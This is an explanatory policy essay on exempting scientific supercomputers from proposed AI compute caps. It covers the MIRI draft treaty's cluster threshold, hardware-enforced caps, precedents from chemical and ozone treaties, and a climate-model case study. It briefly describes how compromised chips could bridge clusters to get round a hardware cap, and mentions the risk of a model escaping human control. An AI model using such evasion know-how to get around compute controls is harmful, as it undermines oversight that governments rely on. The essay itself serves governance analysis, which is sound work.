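# Exempting scientific supercomputers from compute caps: licences and shared international facilities

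## Cluster caps and the scientific computing they would catch

A cluster cap limits the number or combined capacity of AI chips that anyone may link together without special permission. No government appears to have one in force. Researchers who want states to halt or slow the most advanced AI have proposed several, because a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current ability) is trained on thousands of specialised chips working as a single machine. The supercomputers that scientists use for weather, climate, physics and chemistry are built in much the same way, so a cap strict enough to prevent a dangerous training run would also stop a good deal of science unrelated to AI, or at least subject it to inspection.

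One remedy is a licensed exemption, which allows a named facility to exceed the cap for stated purposes and under stated conditions. Governments could limit exemptions to a few inspected centres that many states own together, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or EuroHPC, the European body that buys and runs shared supercomputers. Researchers would keep their large machines, but a government that decided to break the agreement might already have the computer it needed on its own territory.

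### Why the limits fall on linked chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad, but hardware is physical, its owner can keep others from using it, and a handful of companies control its supply. For these reasons, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, see hardware as a promising place to check what developers do. They add that frontier developers use chips in conspicuous quantities, for example more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100s.

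Training depends on the links between chips as well as their number. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training corrects repeatedly. Usually, each chip works through a different share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change, and the chips then average their results before the next round. When the model is too big for one chip's memory, the chips also divide the model among themselves and pass intermediate results along in every round. O'Gara and colleagues write that, with current techniques, training at the frontier needs high-bandwidth connections. The same chips scattered across thousands of offices, on ordinary internet lines, would be poorly suited to it, so a limit on linking chips could hold back training while leaving the chips free for smaller work.

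### Tightly coupled computation

Many scientific simulations need a fast interconnect for a similar reason. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. To find the wind, temperature and pressure in one box a moment later, the program needs the present values in that box and in the boxes that touch it. A supercomputer gives each chip a block of boxes. The chip can work out the inside of its block alone, but along the edges it needs values from neighbouring chips. The computation is called tightly coupled because the chips must swap edge values at every step, and none can start the next step until its neighbours' values arrive.

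A hypothetical example shows how much a slow link between chips could delay a simulation. Suppose the simulation has a million steps, each step keeps every chip busy for one millisecond, and the chips exchange data once per step. The calculation alone takes about 17 minutes. If each exchange adds 10 microseconds, the run takes one per cent longer. If the chips are in different cities and each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, the run takes about 14 hours, and the chips are idle for 98 per cent of it.

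Adding chips makes a simulation's speed depend more on the interconnect. The work inside a cubic block of side *n* grows as *n*³, while its six faces hold 6*n*² values, so the traffic for each unit of work is 6/*n*. Spreading the same grid over eight times as many chips halves *n* and doubles that ratio.

Independent jobs, by contrast, can run on small machines in different buildings. A chemist who wants to test ten thousand compounds against one protein can run ten thousand separate calculations, none of which needs a result from any other, and collect the answers at the end. Some projects combine the two patterns. A forecasting centre may run fifty slightly different simulations of tomorrow's weather, each tightly coupled internally but independent of the others.

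### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposed cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence to lead to human extinction if it is built with anything like present methods. In November 2025 its staff published a model treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and the research that makes training more efficient. Four of the treaty's numbers matter most, though MIRI's staff call all of their numbers best guesses that need further study.

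| Line in the draft | Where it lies | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP in one training run | The developer reports the run beforehand and needs approval |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibition |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP in one training run | Prohibition |
| Covered chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents, by computing capacity or by memory | The owner keeps the chips in a declared facility, under monitoring |

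The draft's training limits are strict by present standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The draft leaves room for exemptions in fields such as medicine.

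The training rules do not cover simulations, because the draft defines a training run as computation that optimises an AI's parameters. A supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second passes 10^22 in under three hours, but the rules do not apply if it spends those hours modelling ocean currents. Scientific computing comes under the agreement through the fourth line, which concerns the size of the machine regardless of how it is used.

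A chip cluster is covered if it exceeds either of two limits, one on computing speed and one on memory. The limits match sixteen H100s, which together perform 15,824 trillion half-precision operations a second and have 1,280 GB of memory. Eight chips as fast as an H100 but with twice the memory would reach the memory limit. Scher and colleagues include memory to prevent illicit training spread over many small sets of chips.

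Chips can count as one cluster in three ways: they are in the same place, the links between separate machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or their owner has networked them to work together. The 25-gigabit figure is higher than the speed of internet connections outside data centres, so it doesn't catch ordinary households. The location test is by far the broadest. One of the draft's own examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, and under the definition's wording they would count even if no cable joined them. The chemist with her independent jobs is therefore also over the limit if she keeps 24 chips in one room.

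The list of examples ends with "every supercomputer", which settles whether scientific machines that run mainly on general-purpose processors are covered. The definitions leave this a little unclear. Under the draft, AI chips can include hardware originally made for another purpose if someone could effectively convert it, and Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. Their working test is whether the chips could train or run an AI and together exceed the limit.

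Article V would require each state, within 120 days of the agreement's start, to bring all its covered clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips' types, quantities, locations and interconnects. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. States could not split clusters into groups of sixteen chips to escape the rule. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. A physics department with thirty chips might have to send them to a bigger site and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues consider a mild burden because cloud customers already work that way.

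Under one clause, states would aim to keep AI chips apart from other computing hardware so that inspectors could more easily tell what the AI chips were doing. This would be awkward for scientific centres, which often house both kinds of hardware in one hall and run many simulations that use both at once. According to the commentary, separation is not strictly necessary, and the inconvenience might outweigh the gain.

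### Why sixteen

The number follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator uses 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 works twice as fast as at half precision, and gets half the theoretical speed out of the chips. The doubling and the halving cancel, so sixteen chips deliver about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second:

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

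10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

Someone with an undeclared set of sixteen could thus reach the monitoring threshold in about a week, but would need two years to complete a run that the agreement forbids. The draft accepts that the shorter run could happen and relies on the longer one being impractical.

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many, and an even lower cap would catch few innocent owners at first. But a cap of 16 is already lower than inspectors could comfortably enforce, because small clusters are hard to find. The commentary rates data centres of 100,000 chips as easy to find, those of 10,000 as probably easy and those of 1,000 as uncertain, and it expects the search to become quite difficult below 100.

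Even so, the threshold might have to drop, and the commentary mentions eight as a possible revision. *Article II* on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, gives a version of the same definitions without the memory test and notes that sixteen is double the limit the book calls clearly safe. The main reason to lower the threshold would be better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of sixteen would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. The draft bans much AI research partly to prevent this. A laboratory buying a computer to use for several years may care as much about later changes to the threshold as about its initial level.

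### Monitoring lines and prohibitive caps

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors monitor clusters larger than sixteen H100-equivalents, but owners may still build them. A national weather service could own ten thousand linked chips, provided that it declared them and admitted inspectors. The draft expects some data centres above the threshold, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, to do no AI work. Such an owner needs no exemption in the strict sense, because the agreement does not forbid what it is doing.

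Two powers in the draft make the distinction less clear. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a set of chips by any available method, the owner must switch the chips off. The coalition could also restrict the speed of the links between chips, to make training hard while keeping finished models easy to run. Slow links would come close to a ban on tightly coupled simulations, so a scientific centre might need relief from that restriction even if it was allowed to operate above the threshold.

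O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs for a prohibitive cap. In the "fixed set", the manufacturer joins a certain number of chips into a pod, and each chip exchanges data at full speed only with the others in its pod. The pod's connection to the outside is deliberately low-bandwidth, which makes it hard to combine pods for a large training run. The chips shut down if they detect new firmware or unauthorised neighbours. A weather simulation too large for one pod would face the same obstacle as a large training run, and a permit alone would not help because the limit is built into the hardware.

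The other design is an adjustable cap. Every chip carries a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip that contacts it, and communicates with no more than a set number of others. Only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change that number, and it could base the number on what the owner is permitted to do. To exempt a facility, the authority would raise the cap only for the chips in that building. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can make the cap adjustable without giving attackers a way to raise it. They also list as unsolved how to enforce limits through networking equipment without harming users who are not training AI.

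*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) considers how governments would impose a fixed set. Regulators would set a maximum cluster size or bandwidth. Data centres could comply fairly soon by fitting slow cables and keeping pods physically apart, with certificates and inspections to confirm it. Limits built into the chips would be harder to undo but would probably take years to develop.

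Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that either approach would last. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that they could distribute large-scale training over links with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required, at comparable performance. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that fixed sets make sense only alongside measures that count total computation. AI developers can redesign training so that chips communicate less often, but weather modellers have much less freedom to do so, because the air at the edge of each block depends on the air in the next one. A cap on interconnect could in time restrict simulation more than the training it was meant to prevent.

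The number of laboratories that would want an exemption also depends on the threshold chosen. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals that set the threshold for a cluster at 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100-equivalents and more than 6,000 times the MIRI figure. Few scientific machines are that large. Demand for exemptions would be strongest under a low cap that prohibited larger clusters.

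Such exemptions raise the problem of breakout, in which a state openly abandons the agreement and tries to train a forbidden model before others can stop it. An exempt centre could shorten the time this takes, because the host state's police or army could seize a large set of chips that are already linked.

### The position in December 2026

No states appear to have agreed on a compute cap by early December 2026, and the most prominent recent proposals would limit AI models rather than computing power. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. On the same day Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. His *We Must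 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather block models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching gains in safety than cap computing power. Such rules would not restrict a climate centre's computer, so science would need no exemption from them.

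Some American legislators want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill, still only a proposal, that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

There is less agreement between governments. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to the American treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included the point. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and the MIRI draft depends on the country as one of its two founding members.

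## What a licence to exceed the cap would permit

Governments that wanted to exempt scientific computing from a cluster cap would first have to decide what to license. They could license a class of work, such as weather forecasting, wherever people do it. They could license a named facility and let its managers choose the projects. They could also allow a set amount of computing for an agreed use, or approve a single project until it ends.

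Treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer already license facilities, quantities and classes of work. The MIRI draft comes closest to licensing a single project.

### One facility and one tonne

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons, but researchers still need small amounts of the most dangerous substances, for example to test gas masks and antidotes. The convention lists these substances, including nerve agents such as sarin, in its Schedule 1. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a state to make or keep them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts that those purposes justify. A state may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

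Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must do so mainly at a "single small-scale facility" that it approves. The convention limits the equipment as well as the product. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. The state sends the convention's secretariat a detailed technical description 180 days before a new facility opens, and gives the same notice of any change. Every year it reports what the facility made and what it expects to make next. Inspectors visit the facility, and on-site instruments monitor the work between visits.

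The rules are looser for smaller quantities. A second facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and others may make up to 10 kilograms each for research or medicine. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for those civilian purposes need not declare its work or admit inspectors. A cluster cap has a similar lower tier, since nobody would routinely inspect a machine below the threshold.

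Britain's facility is at Porton Down, a government defence laboratory, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. International inspectors visited it that year. The convention thus lets a national military laboratory do the most dangerous permitted work with no foreign co-owner. It can do so because the ceiling is so low that a government that seized its own facility would gain very little compared with the 72,000 or so tonnes of chemical weapons that states declared after joining.

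Under a cap of sixteen H100-equivalents, an exempt supercomputer with 10,000 would have 625 times the ordinary allowance. The rule on vessels is probably the most useful part of the chemical precedent, because it would limit what a facility could produce even if the state expelled the inspectors. To copy it, negotiators would have to set a maximum size for exempt machines, based on how quickly such a machine could train a forbidden model.

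### Essential uses of banned chemicals

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, but its members can ask for exemptions for essential uses. UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, which the members agreed in 1992, sets the tests. A use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, the members allow new production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and if existing or recycled stocks cannot meet the need.

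These tests would apply fairly well to computing. An applicant would have to show that the research matters, that it cannot run on machines below the cap, that the team has cut the computation as far as it reasonably can, and that the existing exempt centres have no room for it. A cosmologist could rely on the reference to intellectual life. The chemist with ten thousand independent calculations would fail, because she could spread them over small, separate machines.

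A government nominates a use at least nine months before the members meet, or six months for the fire-fighting chemicals called halons. A panel of experts reports on the quantity, duration and possible substitutes at least three months before the meeting, and the members then decide together. The panel also considers which earlier exemptions should end. A weather service planning its next computer could follow this timetable, but a researcher with a new idea might be delayed by a year.

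Russia's aerospace industry went through this procedure for CFC-113, a cleaning solvent. In 2012 the protocol's chemical experts concluded that the use met the tests and recommended faster work on substitutes, according to UNEP's *Decision XXIV/4*. Two years later, in UNEP's *Decision XXVI/3*, the members authorised 75 tonnes for 2015 and encouraged Russia to complete its phase-out by 2016. The licence specified the country, industry, substance, amount and year.

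The members chose a much looser arrangement for laboratory and analytical work. Since 1994 they have exempted all such work in every country, except for particular uses they later excluded. They moved the exemption's end date to the end of 2021, then abolished the end date in 2019 with UNEP's *Decision XXXI/5*. Laboratories had used less than 160 tonnes worldwide over four years, and the members judged that excluding uses one at a time took more administrative effort than the environmental benefit justified.

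A class licence suits an activity whose total stays small whatever individual users do, which isn't true of scientific supercomputing. A general exemption for science would leave inspectors with thousands of large machines to watch. The history of the laboratory exemption also suggests that an expiry date gives only modest protection, since the members can keep extending it.

Quantity licences are also weaker for computers, because a computer can keep running after its owner has used up the year's allowance, whereas Russia could use each tonne of solvent only once. On the assumptions behind the MIRI threshold, a machine with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 operations in 28 hours. An annual allowance would therefore restrain only owners who obeyed it, and stopping the others would require a physical or technical barrier.

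### Carve-outs and vetoes in the MIRI draft

Under Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert agency, may grant exemptions ("carveouts") for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carveout can let a developer exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit under the agency's oversight. It can also create a presumption that the agency will approve smaller runs that still need its permission.

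The Executive Council can veto the Director-General's decision. At first the council has only two members, the United States and China, and either can block a carve-out alone. The council also appoints the Director-General to a four-year term and can recall them early.

The ordinary approval of a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP works as a licence for a single project, whereas carve-outs cover classes of activity. The American and Chinese inspectors who approve such a run would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

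A medical institute in Japan or Germany would therefore depend on two foreign governments, either of which might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. The chemical convention requires only the approval of the institute's own state, and under the ozone treaty all members decide jointly. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that fewer members can respond faster, and they expect it to admit other powerful states. They give the Director-General no tests comparable to those for essential uses, so an applicant would have little to cite beyond the word "safe".

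Article IV(4) concerns training runs, so it would not help a climate centre that wanted relief from limits on the links between its chips. Under Article VII the agency can apply those limits selectively and vary its inspections by how likely a facility is to do AI work. A centre could ask the agency not to limit its links, but the draft gives it no right to an exemption. The Director-General can also change the cluster size at which monitoring begins, with immediate effect for thirty days, if delay would endanger security.

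### Licences that the chips enforce

Regulators could also build a licence into the hardware, using the adjustable cap that O'Gara and colleagues describe. One version encrypts all data sent between chips. A receiving chip needs the right key to read the data, and the regulator issues keys for as many chips as the owner may link. A university might receive keys for sixteen chips and a national weather service keys for five thousand. The regulator can end the licence by lowering the cap, without anyone having to remove cables. The chips check the cap periodically and restrict or shut down their communication if it has been lowered.

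The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the host computer, but the faster direct links between chips would probably need separate ones. Without those circuits, chips could check one another's identity at random, which would be less secure. Encryption would add time to each exchange, which could slow a tightly coupled simulation.

An adjustable cap is a licence for a facility. O'Gara and colleagues also describe "offline licensing", a hardware licence for a quantity of computation. A chip works only while it holds a cryptographic licence, which expires after a specified amount of computation, and the owner then has to apply for another. Combining the two would limit both the size of an exempt machine and the amount of computation it could do before its owner needed another licence from the regulator.

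Neither device shows what the chips are computing. If a regulator raises a weather service's cap to five thousand chips, the service can also use them to train a language model, unless someone checks the work. A few compromised chips might also get around the cap by connecting clusters that the regulator meant to keep apart, since only the averaged corrections to the model would have to pass between them. The cap would also burden honest owners, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and each replacement would have to be added to the authorised set.

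### What counts as approved science

Whatever the licence covers, someone must decide which work qualifies. Five cases show how hard this is:

- a fluid simulation that solves known equations for the air around a wing
- a weather model that has learned to forecast from decades of past weather, without solving the equations
- a climate simulation in which a small neural network estimates the effect of clouds too small for the grid
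- a protein model that has learned from the sequences of natural proteins and proposes new ones
- a general language model that a laboratory trains to help scientists read papers, write code and plan experiments

Of these cases, the language model is closest to what a cap is meant to prevent. The table shows how four simple rules would treat each case, on the assumption that a good rule would refuse the language model and allow the rest.

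| Case | Purpose: the work is for science | Method: the computation trains no neural network | FLOP: training stays below 10^24 | Output: the results are of one narrow kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation | Admits | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| Learned weather model | Admits | Refuses, wrongly | Admits | Admits |
| Simulation with a network inside | Admits | Refuses, wrongly | Depends on what counts as training | Admits |
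| Protein model | Admits | Refuses, wrongly | Refuses the largest, wrongly | Admits |
| General language model | Admits, wrongly | Refuses | Refuses large new models, but admits some adapted ones | Refuses |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a chemical is allowed depends on its purpose, and a limit on quantity backs up that test. A purpose test alone does little to restrain AI, because a language model for scientists does have a scientific purpose, and a laboratory could say the same of almost any model that helps with research.

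A ban on training any neural network would be the easiest rule to state and would fully protect traditional simulation, but it would also rule out much of the newer work in weather, climate and biology. The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques is more selective. However, protein models and language models often share the same basic design, the transformer, so approving it for protein models would also approve it for language models. The draft also mentions limits on numerical precision as a way to separate AI from other work. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. This difference helps to distinguish a fluid simulation from a language model, but a learned weather model would look much like a language model by this measure.

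Computation is easier to measure than purpose, and for some scientific models a FLOP limit works well. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather model published in 2023, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Each chip can perform about 275 trillion operations a second, so at half the theoretical speed the run comes to:

32 × (2.75 × 10^14) × (2.42 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

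Training GraphCast took about the amount of compute at which the MIRI draft would begin to require approval, far below the level it would prohibit. The 32 chips used together equal about nine H100s in speed and have less memory than sixteen H100s, so the developer could have trained GraphCast without a covered cluster.

Protein models can be much larger. ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took just over 10^24 FLOP to train by the company's count. Without an exemption, the draft would prohibit a training run of that size. Raising the limit for everyone would also allow larger language models.

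A FLOP limit can also miss a general model, because a laboratory can start from one that already exists. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose that a laboratory takes a published model with 70 billion parameters and trains it further on 100 billion tokens of scientific papers:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^11 = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP

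The draft prohibits such further training only above 10^23, so the laboratory would need approval but not an exemption. It would then have a general assistant whose original training may have used far more compute than the draft allows.

When a simulation has a network inside it, it is unclear how much of the computation counts as training. Researchers can train the cloud network separately, which takes little compute, or train it while the simulation runs, correcting it according to how well the whole forecast turns out several days later. Suppose the second method takes 10^23 operations in all and the network accounts for one per cent of them. The work needs American and Chinese approval if the simulation counts as part of the training, but needs no approval if only the network counts, because the total is then 10^21. The draft's wording, "any computational process that optimizes an AI's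 parameters", seems to include the simulation, but negotiators would do better to settle the point explicitly.

A rule about output does best on these cases because it separates narrow results, such as wind speeds and protein structures, from open-ended text and code. But a developer could get round the rule by training a general model and attaching a final stage, easily removed later, that reports only temperatures. The rule would also exclude a narrow chemistry model that wrote its answers in sentences. And it would allow a protein model that might help someone design a toxin, a danger that needs its own controls even if the model has no general abilities.

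A workable definition would probably combine the rules and add one about training data. Computation that adjusts no parameters could have a standing exemption. To train a model, the laboratory would apply for each project separately and declare the data, the output and a maximum number of FLOP. Models that learn from large general collections of text or code would not qualify. A network trained only on weather records is very unlikely to become a general assistant, whatever its owner later adds to it. These declarations would extend a duty that the MIRI draft already places on developers of medium-sized runs.

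### Public science centres and AI

Existing science centres would not fully meet such a definition, because governments are pushing them towards AI. EuroHPC began by buying supercomputers mainly for research. In 2024 European governments changed its founding regulation to add "AI factories", centres where companies and researchers can develop AI models on suitable computers. EuroHPC had selected nineteen AI factories by October 2025.

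The European Commission has also planned "AI gigafactories" for training very large models. In 2025 it planned for each to have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, with €20 billion to support up to five gigafactories. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, one gigafactory would be 6,250 times the MIRI threshold.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the computers and data of its national laboratories into one platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific foundation models, which others can adapt to many tasks, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. A month earlier, the department had announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Equinox was to have 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000. The department also announced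 two machines for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, an AI machine called Lux and a larger supercomputer called Discovery, which is due in 2028.

Some of this work, such as a foundation model for materials or weather, would meet a narrow definition of science, but a general language model in a gigafactory would not. Agents that automate research are harder to classify, since an agent that can plan and run experiments in chemistry may be able to do the same in AI. A licence that named EuroHPC or Argonne without restricting the work would permit whatever their managers and funders chose to do next. A facility licence would therefore need a list of excluded work, and operators would have to give up part of their current plans to get the licence.

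### Exempting a joint AI project

The phrase "CERN for AI" makes this distinction even less clear. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used it in February 2025 for the gigafactories, which many companies and researchers would share. Others use it for a single international laboratory that would develop the most advanced AI for its members.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a consortium with one secure facility, the only place in the world where anyone could train AI above a set amount of computation. A global moratorium would prohibit such training everywhere else, and the consortium's members would monitor AI hardware to maintain it. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the consortium with a global compute cap. Staff with security clearances would work on an isolated network and study how to control very advanced AI, and because of the cap they would not have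 to race competitors. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts the moratorium but exempts no consortium from it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. He argues that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than a project run by a large technology company or a single state. He projects that a frontier training run in 2030 could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 200,000 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

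These bodies would exist to train the models that the cap bars everyone else from training, whereas a science exemption would permit a large machine for work that the cap was not meant to stop.

One argument against exempting a consortium is that the cap exists because nobody knows how to build very advanced AI safely, and shared ownership does not change that. If the cap is low enough that a run above it would still be safe, other governments will also want to exceed it for important projects. If it is high enough that a run above it might be dangerous, the consortium's run carries the same danger, since a model that escapes human control is a threat whoever trained it. An absolute limit may also be easier to defend in public, because people can more readily accept that a danger rules out every project, however worthy, than that one favoured group may take the risk.

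This argument assumes that the danger of a run does not depend on who carries it out. Supporters of MAGIC could answer that a laboratory without rivals can stop halfway, test a model for months and guard it against theft, while a company in a race may do none of these things. Some runs might therefore be acceptable in one careful laboratory but reckless if several competing companies attempted them. This answer gets weaker as models approach a level at which no known precaution is enough. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. But they mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting their ban.

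The argument also applies to their own Article IV(4). If runs above 10^24 FLOP are prohibited because they may be dangerous, a run with a medical purpose may still be dangerous. An exemption is easier to defend when the model is too narrow to pose that danger, as a protein model may be.

Most of the argument for capping compute does not apply to a centre that only runs simulations. The danger comes from trained models, and a simulation of ocean currents does not produce one, whether it takes 10^20 operations or 10^26. A cluster cap still covers the centre's machine because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing. Exempting the centre therefore makes the agreement harder to enforce, but it does not authorise a dangerous training run.

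If some states have an exempt centre for climate research, others will ask for one, and each can name a worthy project. Negotiators could use the ozone treaty's tests to refuse, because a state with enough time on a shared machine would struggle to show that it has no alternative to having its own. This is a reason to prefer a few shared centres to a national exemption for every applicant. But if one of those centres begins to train general language models, the whole argument against the consortium applies to it, and a centre open to thousands of outside researchers would be harder to secure than the closed laboratory in the MAGIC proposal.

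## What researchers would save

An exemption saves researchers the burden of working under the cap, minus the burden of using the licence. Under the cap, calculations take longer, and researchers have to simplify or abandon those that are too big for a small machine. Under the licence, they have to apply, wait and work remotely, and the terms may exclude some projects.

The cap burdens scientists little if crossing it only triggers monitoring, as in the MIRI draft. A cap that prohibits larger clusters burdens them far more, because they must do the same work with fewer chips.

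### A simple model of run time

A simulation's run time has three parts. Some steps must happen one after another however many chips are available. Most of the work divides among the chips, and the chips also spend time exchanging results. With *N* chips, the run time is:

*T*(*N*) = *S* + *W*/*N* + *C*(*N*)

Here *S* is the time for the serial steps, *W* is the time one chip would need to do all the divided work, and *C*(*N*) is the time for communication. If a cap fixes the number of chips at *K*, the researcher has to accept *T*(*K*).

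Suppose a simulation has one hour of serial work, 10,000 chip-hours of work that can be split evenly among chips and, for simplicity, half an hour of communication on any machine. On 10,000 chips it takes 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 hours. On 1,000 chips it takes 1 + 10 + 0.5 = 11.5 hours, and on 16 chips it takes 1 + 625 + 0.5 = 626.5 hours, or about 26 days.

Cutting the machine from 10,000 chips to 1,000 makes the run only 4.6 times as long, because more than half of the original 2.5 hours did not depend on the number of chips. On small machines, the work divided among the chips takes nearly all the time, so halving the number of chips almost doubles the run. Faster chips would not help much under a cap counted in H100-equivalents, because a chip that is twice as fast uses up twice the allowance.

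### Thirty years of climate at one kilometre

ICON is a weather and climate model that German and Swiss institutes develop together. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025), Klocke, Frauen and colleagues used it to simulate the world's atmosphere, oceans, land and carbon cycle on a grid with boxes about 1.25 km across. At that spacing the model can simulate thunderstorms directly, while a coarser model has to estimate their effects statistically.

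The largest run used 20,480 chips of JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, and simulated 145.7 days of climate in each day of computing. The chips are NVIDIA GH200s, which join a general-purpose processor to a graphics chip of the H100's generation, so each counts as roughly one H100-equivalent by speed. At 145.7 simulated days per day, simulating 30 years (10,957 days) would take 75 days.

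Klocke and colleagues also timed the model on smaller sets of chips. It simulated 32.7 days a day on 2,048 chips, 59.5 on 4,096 and, on the Swiss machine Alps, 91.8 on 8,192. The slowest and fastest results are enough to estimate the terms of the run-time model, if serial work and communication together take a fixed time *F*. One simulated day took 2,642 seconds on 2,048 chips and 593 seconds on 20,480:

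2,642 = *F* + *W*/2,048

593 = *F* + *W*/20,480

The solution is *F* ≈ 365 seconds and *W* ≈ 4.66 million chip-seconds. With these values the formula comes within 4 per cent of the other two measurements. It gives the following times under different caps.

| Chips allowed | Simulated days per day | Time for 30 years | Does the model fit in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 (measured speed) | 145.7 | 75 days | Yes |
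| 10,000 | 104 | 105 days | Yes |
| 1,000 | 17 | 1.7 years | No |
| 16 | 0.3 | 101 years | No |

With sixteen chips, the simulated weather would change at less than a third of the speed of real weather, and the run would take 101 years. Perfect scaling, in which run time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, would give 264 years. That figure is too high because sixteen chips would run more efficiently than 20,480. With all 20,480, more than 60 per cent of the run time is fixed, meaning that adding chips does not reduce it.

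The times for 1,000 and sixteen chips are hypothetical, because Klocke and colleagues needed at least 2,048 chips to fit the model. Just storing the simulated world's state takes 8 tebibytes, about seven times the memory of sixteen H100s.

A group under a low cap would therefore choose a coarser grid. If the boxes are 2.5 km across, there are a quarter as many of them and the program can take time steps twice as long. The divided work falls to about an eighth and the fixed time to about half. A 30-year run would then take about 97 days on 1,000 chips and fit in their memory. In practice, a cap of 1,000 chips would halve the group's horizontal detail, and nobody seems to have measured how much worse its predictions would be.

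All these times are probably too short. Klocke and colleagues timed only three simulated hours, left out the start-up time and saved no results along the way. For their real run, they planned to simulate 13 months, not 30 years. A 75-day run would also occupy about 85 per cent of JUPITER, using more than a sixth of its yearly capacity.

Klocke and colleagues suggest that a more practical use of a machine this size would be to run six 30-year simulations at once, three for each of two warming scenarios, with 4,096 chips apiece. All six would finish in about half a year. Each would take longer than it would on 20,480 chips but use half as many chip-hours. A cap of 4,096 chips would not slow this project if six separate machines were available.

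In *ICON simulations nominated*, an announcement by the German climate computing centre DKRZ, Klocke says that simulating 82.5 days per day of computing on 8,000 chips is fast enough for studies spanning decades. Climate researchers would therefore gain much less from an exemption if the cap were several thousand chips than if it were a few hundred.

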